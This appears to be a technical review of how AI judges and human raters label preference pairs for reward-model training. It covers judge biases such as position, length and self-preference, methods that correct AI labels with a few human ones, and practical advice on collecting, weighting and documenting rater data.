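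An AI judge that does well on one benchmark may not do well on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks, and 11 of them moved by four or more places between benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top three on every benchmark.

### Position bias

To test for position bias, researchers show a judge each pair of responses in both orders. Each response comes first once, so an unbiased judge will pick the first position half the time. *Reliability without Validity* found that judges' departure from one half on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If there are no ties, a departure of 0.192 means that the judge's preferred response changed with the order on at least 38% of pairs.

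The average rate at which a judge picks the first position can hide a lot of instability. Suppose a judge picks the first position in both orders on 20 pairs out of 100, and the second position in both orders on another 20. Its average is one half, even though the order decided its verdicts on 40 pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders 55.6% of the time on one dataset. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used a looser definition of inconsistency, which can include a win turning into a tie, and found rates of 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

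The direction of position bias depends on the judge. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first text the higher score about 60% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position in both orders in 795 comparisons of summaries, and in 794 of them it picked the second.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested five language-model judges from 2026 and concluded that position bias had almost disappeared from them. The GPT-5.2 result is a reason to keep checking for it, especially on long texts.

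Position bias does less harm to training than its size might suggest. If the developer randomises the order of the responses, the bias favours no particular kind of response and acts like random label error. Showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes much of the bias.

Another common remedy is to call the pair a tie if the judge picks different winners in the two orders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this raised Gemini Flash's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 4.7 percentage points but made no significant difference to three other judges. On adversarial pairs from LLMBar, another benchmark, it lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, because the rule discarded correct verdicts on clear-cut cases. Averaging probabilities would keep some of these verdicts. For example, if a judge gives the better response a probability of 0.9 in one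 order and 0.4 in the other, the average is 0.65, so that response still wins.

### Length bias

Reversing the order of the answers doesn't correct a preference for long ones, because the same answer is longer in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* measures length bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length. As with human raters, such a correlation doesn't prove bias, because longer answers often contain more information.

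A better test changes the length of one response and checks whether the verdict changes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, lengthening the better response affected the verdicts of all five 2026 judges enough to count as a bias. Some of this effect may be a penalty for padding rather than a preference for length, because a judge that had already picked the better response could change its verdict only by switching away from it.

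### Preference for a judge's own text

A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time may write better answers than its competitors, so the win rate of its own answers can't show whether it is biased.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how a panel of other judges ranks it. If the answer is excellent, the other judges should rank it highly too. Judges still favoured their own answers after the researchers allowed for position and generous scoring. For seven of the eight judges, the preference remained even without a rubric.

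*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the different objection that judges make many mistakes on hard questions, whoever wrote the answers. If a judge wrongly picks its own answer on 30% of such questions, but also wrongly picks comparable answers by other models on 27%, only the remaining three percentage points are evidence of self-preference. When the researchers added this control to four well-known studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured. Half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

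The medical study doesn't fully answer this objection. A judge that ranked answers at random would rank weak answers, including its own, higher than the outside judges did. The study's results are therefore most convincing for judges whose answers the panel ranks highly. Self-preference is probably real, but much smaller than early studies suggested.

#### Names and related models

Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the model's identity weakened self-preference by about 8%. The researchers describe the effect as a model's affinity for its own kind of output rather than recognition of who wrote it.

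In other settings, model names can still strongly affect a judge's choice. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) asked three models to choose the best of three blog posts, one by each model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose its own post 46.7% of the time with no names shown, 60% with the correct names, and 18.5% when its post carried Gemini's name. The study used only 30 posts, so the exact figures may not generalise, but they are a good reason to keep model names out of the prompt.

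Judges in the medical study also favoured answers from other models in their own family, by about as much as they favoured their own answers. This matters for preference data because a developer's judge and the model in training are often related. If only one response in a pair comes from a model related to the judge, the label may partly reflect that relationship.

#### Preference leakage

Preference leakage can occur when a developer trains a model on text or labels from another AI model, then uses that other model or a related one as the judge. The trained model may have learned to produce the kinds of responses the judge scores highly, which would raise its score whether or not people like its responses more. A developer can check for this by comparing scores from a related judge with those from an unrelated one.

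*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) includes a summarization task in which Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied some of the training labels. With one new training method, the model's win rate rose from 65.6% to 69.8% when Haiku was the judge but fell slightly, from 67.7% to 67.0%, when GPT-6 Luna was the judge. The stated aim was to match Haiku's preferences, so the gain was not an error, but it would be misleading as a measure of general quality.

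### Comparing two responses or scoring each alone

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features affect a judge more when it compares two responses or when it scores each one separately. They used four open-weight Llama and Qwen models, all now old, as judges. Two had 3 billion parameters and two had more than 70 billion.

An AI judge first chose the better answer in each pair of MT-Bench answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, under instructions not to change its facts or mistakes. The verdict counted as flipped if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

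| | Paired comparison | Separate scores from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped after the rewrite | 35% | 9% |
| Ties between equally good responses, by judge | 2–7% | 85–93% |

The flip rates were similar for all three features. Some flips may have been reasonable, though, because o3-mini was stronger than the models that wrote the original answers and may have improved more than the answers' tone.

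A second test avoids this problem by using formatting instructions that a program can check. One response followed all three instructions and the other broke at least one. Without added features, both paired comparisons and separate scores identified the better response, most easily when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, the accuracy of paired comparisons fell sharply, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of separate scores barely changed. The ties in the table come from the same set of prompts, but there both responses followed every instruction. The judges could call a tie, but they nearly always picked a winner when they saw the responses together.

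Separate scores may miss small differences between answers. If a judge gives both answers a 6, the developer has no label for the pair, even if one answer is slightly better. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't measure how often it happens. Separate scores seem better suited to criteria such as correctness or following instructions. If two good stories differ only subtly, a direct comparison may be the only way to get a label.

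### Values inherited from the base model

Human labels don't remove the influence of the underlying language model, because reward models usually start as language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", with words about communion, such as "love" and "friendship".

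Among ten leading public reward models, those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models favoured communion words. Because these models also differed in other ways, Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both, to isolate the effect of the base model.

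With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together, and a gap still remained between each of them and a model based on Qwen. A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method included a step that preserves the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

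The difference existed before preference training. Given the same questions, the original Llama model assigned agency words a higher probability than Gemma did. The difference probably persists because few preference pairs require a choice between freedom and love, so the loss does little to change the reward model's scores for such words.

One-word answers differ greatly from ordinary replies, and the researchers didn't train chatbots on these rewards. But their results mean that two developers can use identical human labels and still get reward models with different values. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) that a judge's labels can also pass on traits unrelated to the text it judged.

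### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

A developer with many AI labels and a few human ones could simply mix them, but the judge's biases would then dominate. Xia and colleagues instead use the human labels to measure the judge's errors. The judge also labels every pair in the human set, and the difference between the two kinds of label is used to correct the whole dataset:

corrected loss = DPO loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (DPO loss on the human set with AI labels − DPO loss on the human set with human labels)

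Suppose the judge picks the polite reply in 35% of 100,000 similar pairs. In another 1,000 pairs, the judge picks the polite reply 36% of the time and people pick it 80% of the time. The judge's rate is 44 percentage points too low on these pairs, so the corrected estimate of how often people would pick the polite reply in the 100,000 pairs is 35 + 44 = 79%. Unlike rDPO, which assumes that labels flip at random, this method can correct errors that consistently favour one kind of reply.

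The correction helps most when the judge usually agrees with the human raters. If the judge's labels in this example were unrelated to the raters' choices on individual pairs, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of about 2.5 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. If the judge and the raters disagreed on only one pair in ten, the margin would fall to about 2 points.

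The responses in the human set may also come from a different model than those in the AI set. Xia and colleagues therefore give more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. This works only if the human set covers the kinds of response in the AI set.

The tests used AI judges, each deliberately given a bias toward one position, longer text or its own style. The judges agreed with the target labels on only 63–67% of pairs. The table gives win rates for models trained with DPO on data in which 20% of the pairs had target labels and the rest had AI labels.

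| Task and evaluator | Labels simply mixed | Corrected | Target labels on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, automatic scorer | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The correction closed about 30% to 55% of the gap between using mixed labels and using target labels on every pair. The dialogue results are less certain because each has a margin of error of nearly two points. The main results also omit a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with target labels, which is an important comparison when the judge is wrong so often.

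The target labels came from an automatic scorer for the film reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other two tasks, not from people. The tests therefore show that the method can recover one model's preferences from another's biased labels. No one has yet tested whether it works as well with human raters, who disagree with each other and change their minds.

The method also treats the human labels as ground truth. It assumes that they are independent and, in the DPO version, that they fit the Bradley-Terry model. If the human raters favour long answers as much as the judge does, the correction will leave the length bias in place, because the two sets of labels will not differ in that respect. If only the human raters have the bias, the correction will add it to the AI labels.

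## Collecting and repairing preference data

Human labels can correct an AI judge only if they measure what the developer wants, which depends largely on decisions the developer makes before any rater sees a pair. In Lambert's example of a small labelling contract, worth about $500,000, the buyer and a data vendor agree on written instructions, and the labels then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. A buyer who discovers a badly worded question only then has already spent most of the budget on answers to it.

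### The question and the answer scale

A single overall question, such as "Which response is better?", is the quickest to answer, and the answers can be used directly for training. But each rater decides how much accuracy counts against tone. In *Safe RLHF*, asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised rater agreement. However, separate questions take longer to answer, and the developer has to decide what to do when one response is more helpful and the other is safer.

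Training on extra criteria doesn't always produce a better reward model. Wang and colleagues trained one model on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores alone and another on all five criteria. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, a test made of pairs with a known better response, and the five-criteria model scored 92.4%.

Forcing raters to choose a winner can reveal preferences that a coarser scale misses. When two HelpSteer2 responses had the same helpfulness score, raters who had to choose still leaned consistently towards one in 45.5% of cases. But when a rater has no preference, a forced choice looks the same as a weak preference. Wang and colleagues removed doubtful pairs with the filtering described earlier, which discarded roughly 30% of the pairs they had paid for.

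Asking how much better the winner is costs one more click. To use the answer, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss on each pair by the strength of the preference, m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Multiplying by m raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%. The older method of requiring the score gap to exceed m left it at 91.5%. Multiplying by m gives more influence to raters who tend to use strong words, but averaging several labels per pair limits this.

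### Guidelines and whose preferences they record

Suppose half of a project's raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. On pairs that differ only in length, two raters will agree about half the time. The developer then adds a rule that the shorter of two correct answers wins, and agreement rises to nearly 100%. The raters still have the same preferences, but their labels now reflect the preference of whoever wrote the rule.

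Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers at UCLA wanted to sort television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. They did, but their categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos* together with *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights, which few viewers would have done.

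Kraus and Kroll argue that how precisely a concept should be defined for raters depends on the task. Counting the names in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Judging whether a remark is sexist depends on the rater's own beliefs and experience, and no set of rules can define the concept completely without departing from how people use it. They recommend a small pilot in which the researchers read the disagreements and consider whether clearer wording would resolve them.

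Strict rules are reasonable if the developer wants to impose a standard and says so. Wang and colleagues told raters judging code in HelpSteer3 to consider whether a response had enough comments and followed established coding styles. A company may well want that, but the resulting labels are poor evidence that programmers like heavily commented code.

Leaving "helpful" undefined also causes a problem, because raters then answer different questions. A developer can often specify what raters should judge without suggesting which reply should win, for example by asking, "Which reply would you rather get if you wanted comfort?"

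### Raters, order and fact-checking

HelpSteer3 set stricter requirements for raters of code, science and multilingual responses than for raters of general chat. Expert raters cost more but help most where an ordinary rater can't recognise an error. Kraus and Kroll also recommend practice rounds with feedback, and short sessions to limit fatigue. Practice can also teach raters the trainer's own preferences, so feedback is safest on items with a clear right answer.

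Another choice is whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the responses. Lambert raises the open question of whether using a different person might reduce sycophancy. But it would make long conversations hard to collect, because someone has to pick a reply before the conversation can continue.

Randomising the order of responses takes almost no effort. In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second response on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%, a gap far too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters may have favoured the response they read last. Random order would have ruled out the first explanation and prevented any bias towards the last response from favouring one model.

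Fact-checking aids can make a larger difference. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same raters label three similar sets of pairs, with more help for each successive set, then trained a reward model on each. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

| What raters had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | +0.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and what a good answer needs | +1.1 |
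| Also a strict protocol, search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

Before any relabelling, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be noise, but the gain of 3.2 is well outside that range. Raters had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves.

A rater with an AI assistant may be tempted to copy its answer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes planting tasks on which the assistant deliberately gives a wrong label, and paying a bonus to raters who catch the error. The developer has to pay for the bonuses and for preparing tasks with known answers, but gains a reason to believe that raters are still checking the assistant's labels.

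### More pairs or more labels per pair

If each rater is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

A majority vote over five labels is right 90% of the time, but the extra labels could have gone to new pairs. The earlier result on flipped labels implies that n pairs with error rate e are worth roughly n(1 − 2e)² pairs without errors. With a budget of 15,000 labels, the options compare as follows.

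| Labels per pair | Number of pairs | Majority label correct | Worth in error-free pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 75% | 3,750 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 84% | about 2,360 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 90% | about 1,890 |

Labelling more pairs once each is clearly better than labelling fewer pairs several times, as long as the pairs are free. If preparing a pair costs as much as f labels, a pair with k labels costs as much as k + f labels. Collecting three labels per pair is then better once f exceeds about 1.25, which could easily happen if experts have to write the prompts.

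Other research supports this. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones when the budget is large. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested this trade-off on labels for emotion in conversations. A second additional label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first additional label. Spreading a fixed budget over more items did better at all 15 budget settings, though the paper warns against treating this as a universal rule.

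The arithmetic assumes independent errors, so extra labels don't help against a bias that all the raters share.

Majority voting also assumes that the minority labels are errors. Suppose 75% of people prefer the polite reply and 25% sincerely prefer the blunt one. With one label per pair, the blunt reply wins 25% of comparisons, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With a majority vote of five raters, it wins only 10%, and the gap between the two reward scores roughly doubles, from 1.10 to 2.16.

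Repeated labels are still the only direct way to see how divided raters are. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) show two pairs of summaries, each judged by 22 people. The raters split 11 to 11 on one pair, about a road trip, and all chose the same summary in the other, a difference that one label per pair would not have revealed.

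A sensible compromise is to label most pairs once and a random sample several times. Labelling 1,000 random pairs a second time would use 7% of the 15,000-label budget and give an estimate of the agreement rate to within about three percentage points.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Majority voting gives careful and careless raters equal weight. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. It assumes that every item has one true label and estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often that rater gives each label when the true label is A, B or a tie.

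The method alternates between two steps. Given the current confusion matrices, it estimates the probability of each true label:

P(true label is t) ∝ π_t × C₁(t, first rater's label) × C₂(t, second rater's label) × …

Here π_t is how common label t is overall, and C₁(t, k) is the probability that the first rater answers k when the true label is t. The method then recalculates every rater's matrix, treating the probabilities of each item's true label as if they were known, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

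Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two raters who are each right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B are equally common and nobody calls a tie, the evidence for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the evidence for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A therefore has an 80% probability of being the true label, even though two of the three raters picked B.

#### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to preference pairs. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), needs several labels per pair and a record of who gave each one. RGPO runs the two steps above, picks the most probable label for each pair and drops the pairs it classifies as ties. It then trains with DPO or a similar method, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

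The published formula gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair 0.5, so the weighting is fairly mild. Dropping ties changes the data more. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, compared with about 12% of each dataset under simple vote-counting.

The table gives win rates for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both small models from 2024. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length.

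| Data and model | Benchmark | Before training | DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| MultiPref, Llama | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
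| HelpSteer2, Qwen | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores across DPO and two related methods. On HelpSteer2, though, some of the improvement only made up for losses caused by preference training. Qwen's AlpacaEval score was still lower after training with RGPO than before any preference training.

Most of the gain came from estimating the labels. With Llama on MultiPref, estimation alone raised DPO's AlpacaEval score by about 1.9 points, while weighting alone raised it by 0.2. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether a simpler rule that dropped as many contested pairs would have worked as well. They did compare RGPO with removing labels that raters had marked as unsure, but those made up only 4% of all labels.

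#### Missing rater IDs

Unlike MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, HelpSteer2 does not show who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the list as a rater. They assigned all the first labels to "rater 0", all the second labels to "rater 1", and so on, which combined the labels of roughly 1,000 people into six artificial raters.

The artificial raters' reliability scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the positions carry useful information. But the later positions exist only for pairs that received extra labels, and those pairs may have been harder. The gains on HelpSteer2 can't have come from discovering which people were reliable.

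Even with real rater IDs, reliability estimates require many labels from each rater. In MultiPref, most of the raters with very low reliability scores had labelled only a few pairs.

#### When weighting silences a minority

The method has no independent source of truth, so it judges raters' reliability by how much they agree with the others, especially those who also agree with each other. This works for careless raters. But a rater with the opposite taste in style might agree with the majority on 90% of factual pairs and disagree on 90% of style pairs. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, this rater's estimated accuracy is 50%, and the method gives their labels no weight, even on facts.

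The result is worse for a rater who disagrees with the majority on almost every comparison. If the method estimates this rater's accuracy at 10%, it counts their vote for the blunt reply as strong evidence that the polite one is better.

Huang and colleagues say that the inferred label is a statistical summary and not necessarily the one correct answer, but training uses a single winner per pair. In their examples, creative writing and personal advice get low weights because raters disagree about them, and those are the subjects on which people most reasonably differ. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* distinguishes recovering a hidden true label, as Dawid and Skene do, from describing how people's answers vary.

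Showing raters the same item more than once helps to distinguish those who are careless from those who consistently disagree with the others. The developer can then ask the consistent ones whether they read the criterion differently. Estimating reliability separately for factual and stylistic pairs would also help avoid treating raters as unreliable on facts because their taste differs.

### Dividing pairs between people and AI models

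A developer can ask people to label only the pairs that an AI judge is likely to get wrong. *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), by Miranda and colleagues, who created MultiPref, is about learning which pairs to send to people and which to models.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find the difficult pairs. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. GPT-4o's label is probably right where the reward model's scores clearly agree with it, and the method automatically flips the label where they strongly contradict it. People judge pairs from the doubtful region next to the flipped ones. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and the safest AI labels, and the process repeats.

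Human labels on 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Models trained with DPO on the resulting labels beat the starting model more often than models trained on human labels for every pair did, with win rates of 58.1% versus 55.7% on the Anthropic data and 62.3% versus 60.2% on the summaries.

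But no new raters took part, and Xu and colleagues had changed some of the "human" labels. They first trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the Anthropic data and 20% of the summaries. They wanted to remove errors, and models trained on the resulting labels did perform better. But the reversals also removed sincere disagreement and made the labels easier for another reward model to predict. The 6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many real, inconsistent human labels the method would need.

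Any such system depends on finding the AI judge's mistakes. *ACT as Human* (2025), a study of AI labelling in general, had a model choose which AI labels people should review. The model missed some errors, so if the AI is wrong on 20% of items, reviewing 20% would not correct them all. Adding a 10% buffer to the human review budget nearly closed the resulting accuracy gap on four of six datasets.

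A buffer won't catch errors that the AI judge and the selecting model share, such as a confident preference for long answers. People should therefore also label a random sample of the pairs that both models rate as easy.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models.

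Fewer than 20 people checked preference pairs over about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Liu and colleagues report under 500,000 human-verified pairs, but their reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 a week would give only about 80,000 to 120,000 in that time.

The process began with a small set of human-verified pairs. In each of eight rounds, the researchers tested a reward model on these pairs, searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to its mistakes, and had several language models label these new pairs. They gave the language models similar human-labelled pairs as examples. This stage covered about a million pairs. In a second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining tens of millions without further human help.

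The main 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. In a test on an early version of the data, the average score after eight rounds was 72.2 without curation, 74.5 with AI curation alone and 83.0 with human guidance. Language models trained with the new reward model did better than those trained with Skywork's earlier reward models.

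These results are good evidence that a modest number of careful human labels can improve a very large dataset. They are weaker evidence about human preferences in general, because the raters prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide on, and many of the benchmark questions have a right answer.

Liu and colleagues also compared several ways of labelling with the human-verified labels.

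| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

Raters produced the human-verified labels by following detailed guidelines, and an AI model had drafted many of these for individual pairs. A method that uses the same guidelines will tend to agree with those labels. On subjective pairs, the 84% may therefore reflect how well the models learned the project's standard, and the 76% may partly reflect people who had other preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences.

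### Records that let others check a dataset

Much of the uncertainty about existing datasets comes from information that someone had at the time and didn't keep or release.

| Record | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
| A pseudonymous ID for each rater | Whether errors or tastes belong to particular people |
| Every individual label, including ties and skipped pairs | Agreement before filtering, and which views a majority vote removed |
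| The full guidelines, with the date of each change | What raters were asked to judge, and whether a new rule changed their choices |
| The order in which each rater saw the responses | Whether position affected the choice |
| Some items that the same rater judged twice | How often raters change their own answers |

A record of which labels an AI model suggested would also help, now that many raters work with AI assistants.

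Only the repeated items add much to the cost of labelling. With four hundred of them, spread over many raters and each shown again to the same rater after at least a week or two, a developer could estimate how often raters repeat their own choices to within about four percentage points. The other records mostly need a few extra columns in a file and permission to publish them. Lambert warns that vendors' standard contracts often forbid releasing the data, so a developer who wants outsiders to check a dataset has to negotiate the right to release it before the first batch arrives.
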